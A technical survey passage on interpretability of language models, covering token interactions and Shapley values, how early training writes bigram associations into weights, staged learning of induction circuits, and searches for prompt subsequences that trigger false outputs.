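The table compares this case with two others, again for a rare output and rare, unrelated tokens. The association and interaction columns list the values for $a$, $b$ and the pair, followed by their sum.

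| How $a$ and $b$ act | Log-odds added by $a$, $b$, both | Associations $\Psi$ | Interactions $I$ | Shapley values of $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 (sum 4) | 1, 1, 0 (sum 2) | 1, 1 |
| Only together | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 (sum 3) | 0, 0, 3 (sum 3) | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Either is enough | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 (sum 6) | 2, 2, −2 (sum 2) | 1, 1 |

The pair in the last row has a negative interaction, although adding the second token never lowers the log-odds. The −2 only corrects for counting the same effect twice. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) avoids such corrections by also allowing "OR" interactions, which apply when any token in the set is present. A single OR interaction of 2 would describe the last row. But using both types gives more terms than outputs to explain, so the exact decomposition is no longer unique.

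The last column shows the Shapley value, a common way of giving each token a single importance score. It divides every interaction equally among the tokens in the set and adds up each token's shares:

$$\text{Shapley}(i) = \sum_{A \ni i} \frac{I(A)}{|A|}$$

*Diagnosing the Compositional Knowledge of Vision Language Models from a Game-Theoretic View* (2024) credits this relation to Harsanyi's 1963 work. Dividing the interactions loses information. In the table, each token has a Shapley value of 1 whether the two tokens act separately or duplicate each other, but removing one token lowers the log-odds by 1 in the first case and not at all in the second.

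A prompt with $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets, each with an output, and the formula rewrites these $2^n$ outputs as a baseline and $2^n - 1$ interactions. The sum is exact for any function, so its exactness is not evidence that a model represents subsets of tokens. The sum is informative only if most of the interactions are close to zero, as *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports for language models.

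### What "removing" a token means

A transformer has no input that means "no token here", so every value of $v$ depends on what the researcher puts in the gap. *Learning to Understand* (2024) gives the example of a movie review that reads "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "fails" leaves "Her acting never to impress", so the output partly reflects how the model handles broken grammar. Deletion also moves the later tokens to new positions.

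The alternative is to replace the removed tokens with something else. Ren and colleagues use fixed baseline values, and *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) replaces the embeddings of all tokens in a removed phrase with one meant to carry no information. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) examines whether any such replacement is neutral. In the prompt about Dax and Wug, suppose the log-odds of "baker" against "pilot" are 3. Replacing the last "Dax" with "Someone" might lower them to 0, and replacing it with "Wug" might lower them to −3. The effect of the last "Dax" is then either 3 or 6, depending on the replacement.

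The interaction between tokens also depends on the output scale. Ren and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer, and on this scale the two tokens that act separately have no interaction. However, the probability of $y$ rises from 0.10% to 0.27% with either token alone and to 0.73% with both, so the interaction in probability is $0.73 - 0.27 - 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.29$ percentage points.

Computing all the interactions exactly for $n$ tokens takes $2^n$ runs of the model, which is about a million for 20 tokens and $10^{30}$ for 100. Researchers therefore either group tokens into phrases, which hides any interaction within a phrase, or look only for the largest interactions.

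Another shortcut is to fit a formula that contains only small sets. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does this with features instead of tokens. (A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection.) The best fit then depends on how often each subset appears in the data for the fit. Suppose two tokens add 3 to the log-odds only when both are present, and we fit a formula with a constant and one effect per token:

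- If all four subsets count equally, each token gets an effect of 1.5.
- If we leave out the empty set, each token gets 3, with a constant of −3.
- If we leave out the full pair, each token gets 0.

### Interactions and the terms of the logit

Each subset interaction would equal the corresponding term $\hat\Psi(y,u)\,\omega(u)$ if $v$ were the logit of $y$ and the scaling value of each subsequence were a fixed number when all its tokens are present and zero otherwise. The sum for the logit would then have the same form as the sum over interactions, and only one set of interactions can reproduce all $2^n$ outputs.

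This does not hold exactly, because attention makes the scaling values depend on what else is in the prompt. In the earlier one-layer example, a head that attended to "keep" raised the logit of "mind" by 3.64, and adding one distracting token with a high attention score cut this to 0.19. The distracting token has an output score of 0 for "mind", but if removing a token means leaving it out of the softmax, its interaction with "keep" is still $0.19 - 3.64 = -3.45$. Competition for attention can therefore produce an interaction between two tokens even when the model has no embedding for that pair.

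The same alternating sum can also be applied to hidden states. The substitution proposed earlier as a test for pair vectors replaces $h(\text{Dax}, \text{baker})$ with $\hat h$. The difference between the two is the interaction of "Dax" and "baker" in the hidden state, where "removing" a word means replacing it with its counterpart from the other sentence.

### Many sets of coefficients for one hidden state

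Interactions are unique once we fix how to remove tokens, but the coefficients $\mu$ are not unique if there are more embeddings than dimensions. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, with $\varphi(a) = (1, 0)$, $\varphi(b) = (0, 1)$ and $\varphi([a,b]) = (0.71, 0.71)$. The state $h = (1, 1)$ is the sum of the vectors for $a$ and $b$. It is also about 1.41 times the vector for the pair, or half of each token's vector plus about 0.71 times the pair's vector.

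In general, if there are more embeddings than dimensions, some numbers $c_u$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_u c_u\,\varphi(u) = 0$. For any number $k$,

$$h = \sum_u \mu_u\,\varphi(u) = \sum_u (\mu_u + k\,c_u)\,\varphi(u)$$

With a million embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 995,904 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the hidden state.

An analyst cannot tell from the model's output which coefficients are right, because every later layer receives only $h$. In the small example, suppose $y$ has an output score of 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The pair's score is then $0.71 \times (2 + 1) = 2.12$, since all three scores come from the same matrix. The analyst can attribute the logit of 3 to the two tokens, as $2 + 1$, or entirely to the pair, as $2.12 \times 1.41$, and get the correct logit either way.

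Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) show in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if the unembedding matrix or an output-value circuit has to recover a feature from the hidden state, all states with the same value of that feature must agree along one direction, but can differ freely in every direction orthogonal to it. The readout therefore determines the direction the model reads from, but not which vectors make up the state. They also argue that when the vocabulary is much larger than $d$, the best arrangement builds each token's output vector from a smaller set of shared features. Either a set of these features or a set of subsequence embeddings could fit the same hidden states.

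### What sparsity and positivity add

One way to choose among the possible sums is to prefer the one with the fewest terms. In the example above, this selects the pair vector even if the model added two token vectors. This mistake arises because the three embeddings in the example overlap heavily. It is impossible for short sums of nearly orthogonal embeddings.

To see why, suppose every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon$ and that $k$ embeddings with nonzero coefficients sum to zero. Take the dot product of this sum with the embedding that has the largest coefficient, of size $c$. That embedding contributes $c$, and each of the other $k-1$ contributes less than $\varepsilon c$, so they can cancel it only if $k - 1 > 1/\varepsilon$. Subtracting two different sums for the same hidden state gives a combination that equals zero, so together the two sums must use more than $1 + 1/\varepsilon$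 embeddings. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they must use at least 12, so if a hidden state is a sum of five embeddings, every other exact sum for it has at least seven.

This is a worst-case bound, and random embeddings do much better. Any $d$ random vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, so two different sums that equal the same vector exactly must together use more than $d$ embeddings. But a fit to a real hidden state always leaves some error, and many more combinations can approximate a vector than can match it exactly.

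Requiring positive coefficients helps much less. Three unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 120° to each other, sum to zero. Adding the same number to all three coefficients therefore leaves the state unchanged, so $(1, 0, 0)$, $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, -1, -1)$ all describe the same state, and any negative coefficients can be removed this way. In $d$ dimensions, if there are many more than $2d$ random embeddings, almost certainly no half of the space contains them all, and every vector is then a positive sum of them. A million embeddings in 4,096 dimensions could fit any hidden state with positive coefficients, so a good fit would not be evidence for the theorem's description.

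The theorem is more restrictive because it requires a coefficient of zero for any subsequence missing from the prompt. Suppose only 200 of the chosen subsequences end at the current token and their embeddings are linearly independent. The coefficients are then unique, and most vectors in 4,096 dimensions are not a weighted sum of those 200 embeddings. Testing whether a hidden state is such a sum is worthwhile because the test could fail. However, it requires a small set of chosen subsequences and their embeddings. The designer picks the embeddings in the construction, but researchers studying a trained model would have to estimate them from the same hidden states they want to explain.

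### Model, data and analyst

The table shows what each quantity depends on besides the model's weights.

| Quantity | Changes with the prompt | Changes with the set of inputs | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient $\mu$ | yes | no | the embeddings, and a rule such as sparsity if several sums fit |
| Scaling value $\omega$ | yes | no | the same as for $\mu$ |
| Learned association $\hat\Psi$ | no | no | the embeddings |
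| Subsequence association $\Psi$ | no | yes | which inputs to count |
| Subset interaction $I$ | yes | no | how to remove tokens, and the output scale |

If the embeddings are given, as in the theorem, $\mu$, $\omega$ and $\hat\Psi$ describe the model. If the embeddings have to be estimated, all three also partly reflect the estimation method. $\Psi$ describes the model and the data together, and it doesn't involve hidden states, so one can measure it without accepting the theorem. The definitions don't require $\hat\Psi$ to agree with $\Psi$. If the two agree in a trained model, it must be because training adjusted the output-value circuit to match how often tokens follow each other in text.

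## How training writes associations into the weights

The learned association $\hat\Psi$ is a score that the model's matrices compute for a pair of vectors. These matrices start out random or near zero, so the associations have to come from training.

### A matrix as a memory for pairs

The outer product $vu^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_iu_j$. If $u$ has length 1, multiplying this matrix by $u$ gives $v$, so the matrix stores a link from $u$ to $v$. Adding a second outer product stores a second link:

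$$W = v_1u_1^\top + v_2u_2^\top, \qquad Wu_1 = v_1 + (u_2\cdot u_1)\,v_2$$

Suppose a matrix has to link "Barack" to "Obama" and "Isaac" to "Newton". Let the input vectors be $(1, 0)$ for "Barack" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "Isaac", and the output vectors $(1, 0)$ for "Obama" and $(0, 1)$ for "Newton". The sum of the two outer products is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "Barack" this gives $(1, 0.6)$, a score of 1 for "Obama" and 0.6 for "Newton". For "Isaac" it gives $(0.6, 1)$. The right answer scores higher both times, but the wrong one gets a score equal to the overlap between the two inputs.

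In 4,096 dimensions, random unit vectors overlap by about 0.016. If training has stored the link from "Barack" to "Obama" 100 times as strongly as the link from "Isaac" to "Newton", that overlap gives "Obama" a score of 1.6 after "Isaac", against 1 for "Newton". So a link can fail because training stored it too weakly, even when the matrix has plenty of room for it.

In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues used this picture to study how transformers learn. They wrote down the sum of outer products that each matrix should contain, then computed how much of that sum training had stored in the actual weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti applied the same idea to factual recall in 2024.

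### What the first gradient steps write

Gradient descent produces outer products by itself. Let the logits be $Wu$, let $p$ be the predicted probabilities, and let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the actual next token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(e_y - p)\,u^\top$$

With four tokens in the vocabulary, all weights at zero and $\eta = 1$, each token starts with a probability of 0.25. If $u$ has length 1, the step adds 0.75 to the logit of the correct token and subtracts 0.25 from each of the others. If the same example appears again, the correct token already has a probability of 0.475, so its logit rises by only 0.525.

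In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculated the combined effect of such steps over a whole corpus of ordinary text. They kept only the leading term of each gradient, which dominates while the learning rate times the number of steps is small. Their model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Tokens enter as one-hot vectors, so every matrix is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. All weights start at or very close to zero, and each step uses the full dataset.

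At the start, the model gives every token the same probability, and only the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gets a gradient. The first step sets it to $\eta \bar B$, where

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

Here $P(i)$ is how often token $i$ occurs, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ directly follows it, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary has 3,000 words, "in" makes up 2% of the text, and "the" follows it 30% of the time. The entry from "in" to "the" is then about 0.006. If a first name makes up 0.01% of the text, the entry from it to a surname is only about 0.0001, or 60 times smaller, even though that surname always follows it.

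The gradient for each matrix passes through the matrices after it, so the others have to wait. The output-value circuit starts to change at the second step and the query-key circuit at the third. After $s$ steps, in every layer,

$$W_U \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad W_{OV} \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top, \qquad W_{QK} \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q$$

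With $\eta = 0.005$ and $s = 5$, the three factors in front are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002. A model at this stage predicts mostly from bigrams, uses the context a little, and spreads its attention almost evenly.

Im and colleagues build these expressions from three statistics of the text, which they call basis functions:

- The bigram mapping $\bar B$ links a token to those that directly follow it. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it links "red" to "ball" and "truck".
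- The interchangeability mapping $\bar B^\top\bar B$ links tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
- The context mapping $\bar\Phi$ links a token to those that occur anywhere before it. For "fish", these include "pond" and "lake".

Im and colleagues chose these from each word's 30 strongest links, so the examples show the kind of link but not how much noise the full lists contain.

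When a head attends to "pond", the matrix $\bar\Phi^\top$ maps it to words that tend to come later in a text about ponds, such as "fish". Then $\bar B^\top$ from the output-value circuit and $\bar B$ from the unembedding matrix extend the association to words that could appear in place of "fish". The table $\bar Q$ directs attention to earlier tokens that, through these mappings, make the actual next word more likely.

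The context mapping is a statistic on two-token subsequences with a gap of any length. Longer subsequences have no entries, because every matrix in this model is a table over pairs of tokens. The theory therefore can't explain how training would create a separate vector for a phrase like "Dax is a baker".

### How long the match lasts

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model of this kind, trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between each trained matrix and the predicted one, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated matrices of this size. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs (passes through the data). With a learning rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 for every matrix after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

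The first of these results is less impressive than it looks. At a tenth of the learning rate, 100 epochs take the model about as far as the first ten epochs of the faster run. The faster run goes well beyond the start of training, with the loss falling from 8.00 to 5.35 nats, but a model guessing uniformly among about 210 words would have the same final loss. A cosine of 0.7 means the predicted table accounts for about half of the squared norm of the weights.

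For three layers, 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the proof's conditions allow only five training steps, while 100 epochs of the experiment took 3,200. Even after five steps, the error margin for the query-key circuit is over a thousand times the factor in front of $\bar Q$, and $\bar Q$ is too small to make up the difference because it is an average of products of frequencies. The evidence for the match therefore comes from the measurements.

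To see how much the predicted part of each matrix matters, Im and colleagues removed it from the model with the higher learning rate, one matrix at a time:

| Matrix without its predicted part | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Query-key circuit, one layer | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Output-value circuit, one layer | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Unembedding matrix | 8.287 |

Without its bigram table, the model has a higher loss than the roughly 8.01 it would get from blind guessing. The predicted attention pattern makes almost no difference to the loss. The theory explains well what the early model copies and outputs, but it explains little about any attention that affects the model's predictions.

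Im and colleagues also studied a full-sized architecture, using checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They couldn't compare weights directly because the model has feed-forward layers and several heads per layer. Instead, they fed it single tokens and checked whether the similarities between the resulting vectors matched those in the predicted tables. Early in training, the agreement was strong in every layer except in the first layer's attention. It then weakened, starting in the earlier layers, and heads in a middle layer specialised sooner than those in an early or a late one. This comparison is much coarser than the one on TinyStories because it averages over heads and uses no context.

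### Why rare links get little training

In the bigram table, the gradient for each row is multiplied by the frequency of that row's token. If training changes only that table, each row follows the same kind of path at a speed proportional to its token's frequency. The name in the example is 200 times rarer than "in", so its row takes 200 times as many steps to get equally far.

Sun and colleagues derive a similar rule for subsequences. They split the gradient of the loss into one part $\Delta(u,y)$ for each subsequence $u$ and next token $y$, and bound its size:

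$$|\Delta(u,y)| \;\le\; C\,\big(\lVert W_{OV}\rVert + \lVert W_{KQ}\rVert\big)\; P(u \sqsubseteq s)\;\Big|\,\mathbb E_{s \sqsupseteq u}\big[\hat p(y \mid s)\big] - P(y \mid u \sqsubseteq s)\Big|$$

The factor $P(u \sqsubseteq s)$ is the share of training sequences $s$ that contain $u$. The last factor is the gap between the average probability the model gives $y$ in those sequences and how often $y$ actually follows. $C$ is a constant, and the norms measure the size of the last layer's two circuits.

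The rule follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit for $y$. For each sequence, this gradient is the predicted probability of $y$, minus 1 if $y$ is the actual next token. Summing it over the sequences that contain $u$ gives the number of those sequences times their average error.

Suppose a subsequence occurs in 1% of sequences, and the model gives its usual continuation a probability of 0.1 when the correct probability is 0.3. The frequency times the gap is $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$. For a fact that occurs in one sequence in ten million and that the model gets completely wrong (a gap of 1), the product is 0.0000001, which is 20,000 times smaller. Sun and colleagues conclude that models learn rare facts poorly and fall back on common associations that are wrong in the particular case.

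Sun and colleagues' statement that frequent subsequences get stronger learning signals is plausible but doesn't follow from their result, which is an upper bound. The bound supports part of the statement, because it guarantees that a rare subsequence has little effect on the gradient, provided the norms stay moderate. But a frequent subsequence with a large gap can still have little effect, because the true value can be anywhere below the bound. The contributions of different subsequences to the gradient can also cancel.

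The proof relies on the simplifying assumptions that attention is linear, without the softmax, and that every training sequence ends in the same token. The query in the last layer is therefore fixed, whereas in ordinary training each position has its own token and query. The bound applies to raw gradients. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which may reduce the disadvantage of rare links.

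The derivation also starts from hidden states that are already sums of subsequence embeddings, as in Sun and colleagues' theorem. It takes gradients with respect to the scores in the last layer, not the weights that would have to create the embeddings. So it describes how a model that already has subsequence embeddings might learn to use them, but gives no reason to expect training to produce them.

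### How the ability to form new links emerges

To link "Dax" to "baker", the model has to learn the induction circuit, whose second layer matches the current token with information written by the first. Bigram training alone cannot create this link. Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022 that induction heads appear within a short window of training. Bietti and colleagues found that their model learned general bigram statistics before it learned the induction head. They also found that the circuit formed from the top down, with associations in later matrices forming first and making it possible for the query-key circuits to learn where to attend.

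Muşat and colleagues proved such an order for the three numbers that make up the circuit in their simplified model, which has to recall one label from a list of $N$ item-label pairs. They count each number as having emerged when it reaches ½, starting from zero:

| Number | What it controls | Time to emerge |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | outputting the label that the second layer retrieves | proportional to $N$ |
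| $\beta$ | matching the item in question with the traces in the second layer | proportional to $N^2$ |
| $\alpha$ | attending from each label to its item in the first layer | proportional to $N^2$, after $\beta$ |

The first layer is the last to learn during training. With 50 pairs, an untrained second layer averages all 101 positions. That average contains the right label at a strength of about 1%, which is better than outputting nothing, so $\gamma$ has a nonzero gradient from the start. This gradient shrinks like $1/N$ because a longer list dilutes the right label.

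Once $\gamma$ has grown, the second layer benefits from attending to the right label. The untrained first layer also averages everything up to each position, so the 50th label, at position 100, contains 1% of the 50th item, and no earlier label contains any of it. The second layer can use this trace, but it is only about $1/N$ strong, and the right label starts with only about $1/N$ of the attention. The gradient for $\beta$ is therefore proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ has grown, a stronger trace is immediately useful, so $\alpha$ grows quickly.

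Doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the time until the circuit is complete, and the training runs fit this pattern. Muşat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that text in which a word recurs in clusters could make the circuit form sooner by shortening the distance between a word and its earlier occurrence.

The proof of the timing covers only a setting where all the vectors are exactly orthogonal, the other 16 numbers in the model stay at zero, the question is always about the last pair, and training is a continuous flow without random noise. A language model can also lower the loss in ways that don't use the circuit, and the diversity of the training data can determine which of these it learns. The result is therefore better evidence for the order of the steps than for how long they would take in a real model.

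### Why training pauses on shorter contexts

An induction head that matches one token gives bigram estimates. If the next token depends on the last two or three tokens, the model has to match longer contexts, and it tends to learn to do so in stages. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a transformer on sequences in which each token depends on the three before it. The loss stayed on a long plateau before each drop, and the plateaus lay at the losses expected from counting single tokens, then pairs, then triples. Edelman and colleagues had reported such stages earlier.

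Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus by showing that the gradient is almost zero at these intermediate solutions. Suppose the next token depends on the last two, and is B with probability 0.9 after "A A" and 0.3 after "B A". The two contexts are equally common. A model that uses only the final A does best by giving B a probability of 0.6, which is 0.3 too low after "A A" and 0.3 too high after "B A". If a small change to a weight affects the prediction in the same way in both contexts, the two errors cancel, and the gradient for that weight is zero.

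To tell the contexts apart, a first-layer head has to write a trace of the token before the A, and the second layer has to compare that trace. Both parts are at zero in the solution that Varre and colleagues construct. Since neither part has any effect without the other, the gradient for each is zero.

The cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Let $c$ be the scale of the attention scores, $T$ the sequence length, $p$ the true probabilities given the shorter context and $\hat p$ the estimate from counting. The size of the gradient is at most of the order of

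$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\,\lVert p - \hat p\rVert^2 \;+\; T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}$$

The second term comes from the small amount of attention that goes to positions without a match. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $c = 20$, it is about 0.00001. The first term comes from estimating frequencies from a finite sequence. Varre and colleagues say it shrinks exponentially with $T$, but the average squared error of a frequency estimated from $T$ observations normally shrinks like $1/T$. If $c$ grows in proportion to $T$, as they assume, the gradient still goes to zero, but much more slowly, like $1/\sqrt T$.

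Training doesn't necessarily end at a point with no gradient. Noise or the curvature of the loss can move the model away, and the plateau lasts until then. The theorem doesn't predict how long that takes or prove that training reaches these points. The evidence that it does comes from an experiment with a two-layer model, five possible tokens and sequences of 32 tokens in which each token depends on the previous two. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Finally, one of them shifted to the token two positions back, and the loss fell again.

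The plateaus also show how loose a bound based on frequency times gap can be. On a plateau, the model's predictions are wrong in very common contexts, yet the weights barely change. A common pattern can go unlearned for a long time if the model needs two parts to use it and has neither.

Contexts with gaps produce the same kind of stationary point. Under certain assumptions, a model that matches only the token two positions back, ignoring the one in between, would also have almost no gradient. With the randomly drawn probability tables in the experiment, that token is as informative as the previous one, so the theorem doesn't explain why both heads attended to the previous token first. The averaging in Muşat and colleagues' account might explain this. An untrained head at position $i$ gives each token up to that point $1/i$ of its attention, so a token's trace is slightly stronger one position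 later than two positions later. That small difference might be enough to make the model learn to use adjacent tokens before it learns to skip tokens.

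## Whether particular subsequences drive a model's output

If training has linked a subsequence to a wrong answer, the model should give that answer whenever the subsequence appears, even if the rest of the prompt changes. Sun and colleagues give an example from Olmo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". The correct continuation is "Elvis Crespo", but the model can continue with "Elton John". Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. John composed music for that film, but the added sentence gives no reason to choose him.

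Researchers can test for such triggers without looking at hidden states, by changing the prompt and counting how often the wrong answer returns.

### Searching for a trigger

Sun and colleagues start from a prompt and a false output that it produced, and search for the subsequence of the prompt with the strongest association $\Psi$ with that output:

1. They make 512 variants of the prompt. In each, they replace randomly chosen tokens with tokens that have similar embeddings. For example, "born" may become "died" or "founded", and "6" may become "5" or "7".
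2. They run the model on the variants and use the results to estimate $\Psi$ for each single token of the prompt. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest values.
3. They extend each of these 20 by one more token from the prompt in every possible way, keep the best 20 results, and repeat. The search reports the best subsequence of each length.

Keeping only 20 candidates at each step (a "beam width" of 20) makes the search feasible. A 30-token prompt has about 155 million possible 15-token subsequences, but the search evaluates at most 580 candidates of each length. The estimates are noisier for longer subsequences because fewer variants contain them. If each token has an 80% chance of staying in a variant, a given 10-token subsequence appears in full in about 55 of the 512 variants, and a 20-token one in about six.

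In one example, GPT-4o was given a link to a preprint from October 2014 and asked to summarise it, but it summarised a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". The search returned most of the web address and some digits of the preprint's number, including those for the date. Sun and colleagues then put these tokens into new prompts, including one made up mostly of random tokens in several scripts and one about a cat jumping over the moon. Both contained a link with a different number from the original, and GPT-4o named the Adam paper both times.

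Sun and colleagues mention that other well-known papers can also come up. The association may therefore be a fairly loose one between links to preprints from about that date and famous machine-learning papers.

### How often the false output returned

For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues used seven kinds of question from HALoGEN, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce false statements. They kept half of each question's tokens, in order, and filled the gaps in four ways:

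- BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, supplied the other tokens.
- They inserted random tokens.
- GPT-4o-mini filled in the blanks to make a coherent sentence.
- ChatGPT wrote a new sentence around the kept tokens.

They made 25 prompts of each type and measured how often the false output reappeared. For comparison, they used four attribution methods to choose the same number of tokens. These methods score each token's importance in the original prompt, using attention weights or gradients, for example. The table gives the average percentage of new prompts in which the false output returned.

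| Type of question | Llama-70B, search | Llama-70B, best attribution method | Olmo-7B, search | Olmo-7B, best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that import code packages | 47.5 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| Biographies | 29.0 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Lists based on a false assumption | 18.7 | 6.1 | 57.6 | 28.1 |
| Prime numbers | 70.4 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| US senators | 42.9 | 11.1 | 30.1 | 13.7 |
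| Counting items | 86.8 | 58.4 | 75.5 | 64.1 |
| Scientific references | 30.1 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 27.4 |
| Average (single best method) | 46.5 | 19.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 |

When only a quarter of the tokens were kept and the rest were filled in at random, both models still produced the false output more than 20% of the time, even though most of those prompts were gibberish.

How often a false output reappears still depends heavily on the surrounding text. In Llama-70B, false code imports reappeared in 61.1% of the prompts filled in by GPT-4o-mini, but in only 28.7% of those filled in with random tokens. False biographical details reappeared in 48.0% of the prompts filled in by BERT, but in only 7.6% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote around the kept tokens.

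### What the comparison measures

The search has an advantage over the attribution methods because it optimises nearly what the test measures. For a given output, $\Psi$ is highest when the output's probability given the subsequence is highest, and the test estimates that probability in other contexts. The attribution methods identify tokens that mattered in the original prompt, and those tokens may not have the same effect in other contexts. Their lower scores therefore don't show that their results are wrong for the original prompt. The search results still aren't circular, because the test contexts differ from the ones used in the search.

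The comparison doesn't include a random half of the tokens, which would be a more informative control. In the counting questions, keeping the tokens with the highest attention scores brought the false output back 58.4% of the time in Llama-70B, though the search may have chosen some of the same tokens. The small number of possible answers to these questions may partly explain that rate. Sun and colleagues also replaced tokens only in the question and left the system prompt unchanged. In the prime-number task, the system prompt included an instruction to give a factorisation if the number was not prime, which made a factorisation likely even when the question was full of random tokens.

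The score also counts a string of tokens even when it is correct in the new prompt. When Llama-70B was asked to list the planets whose names contain the letter "l", it wrongly included Neptune. In one of the new prompts, it listed planets with the letter "t", and Neptune was a correct answer. In another example, the target was "Anno Domini", which Olmo-7B had given as the title of a reference. The new prompts asked what "AD" means on a calendar, and the model correctly answered "Anno Domini".

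Sun and colleagues selected the 100 prompts of each type whose false output recurred most often when they repeated the prompt, so the percentages describe unusually stable errors. A false statement that appears once in twenty attempts may have no comparable trigger.

### The match with the training corpus

If these associations come from training, they should reflect how often the tokens occur together in the training text. Sun and colleagues could check this for Olmo-7B because its training corpus, Dolma, is public. It contains about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens. Among the documents that contain a trigger, they measured the share that also contain the false output after it, with gaps allowed. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with the rate at which the model produced the false output again.

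A correlation of 0.72 means that a straight-line fit accounts for about half of the variance. This correlation is good evidence that the model's false outputs follow its training data, but weaker evidence that the triggers cause them. Suppose one answer appears in 50% of all documents and 50% of the model's outputs, whatever the prompt contains, while another appears in 5% of each. The two measures would correlate perfectly even though no trigger has any effect. Dividing each rate by the answer's overall frequency, as $\Psi$ does, would remove this problem.

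### Triggers without subsequence embeddings

A trigger of several tokens also doesn't have to work as a unit. Suppose the log-odds of a false answer are −4, and each of three tokens adds 2 regardless of the others:

| Trigger tokens present | Log-odds | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |

The search would find all three tokens, and the model would repeat the false answer in most new prompts that contain them. But every subset interaction is zero on this scale, and the model doesn't need a vector for the three tokens together.

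In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues found that GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. They call this context hijacking. They tested it on 21,919 factual prompts, each paired with a false answer, by adding sentences such as "Do not think of Guam" before the prompts. In GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B, this made the false answer beat the true one more often, and repeating the sentence strengthened the effect. Words related to the false answer also worked, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", so copying can't fully explain the effect.

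Jiang and colleagues then constructed a one-layer transformer for an artificial task in which the model has to output a token related to those in the context. The model spreads its attention evenly over the context, and its value matrix links each token to related outputs. They proved that this model, whose output doesn't depend on word order, solves the task almost perfectly if the context is long enough.

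Hijacking works on the model in the same way as on the larger ones. Suppose that, before averaging over the context, "Eiffel" adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and each mention of "Chicago" adds 2 to the score of "Chicago". The model outputs "Paris" if the context mentions "Chicago" once (3 to 2), but "Chicago" if it does so twice (4 to 3). "Chicago … Chicago" would therefore trigger the wrong answer, although the model contains only links between single tokens.

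Sun and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with their theorem about hidden states but don't favour it over simpler mechanisms. They show that part of a prompt can be enough to reproduce some false outputs. If reproducing them had always required nearly the whole prompt, a small set of short subsequences would have described the model's behaviour poorly. The experiments don't test whether word order matters, because the kept tokens always appear in their original order. Shuffling those tokens in the new prompts would show whether the trigger is a subsequence or just a set of words.

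### How few interactions reproduce an output

Subset interactions distinguish tokens that affect the output jointly from tokens whose effects simply add up, but computing all of them is feasible only for short inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that can handle inputs of about 1,000 parts, where a part may be a word, a sentence or a patch of an image. The method relies on most interactions being close to zero, which earlier studies, including that of Ren and colleagues, had found in neural networks.

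The method replaces parts of the input with a mask token, records the model's output, and fits a formula to the results. Let $f(S)$ be the output when only the parts in $S$ remain. The fitted formula is

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T\in\mathcal K} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

where $\mathcal K$ is a small collection of sets and $F(T)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the set $T$. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat f(S)-f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

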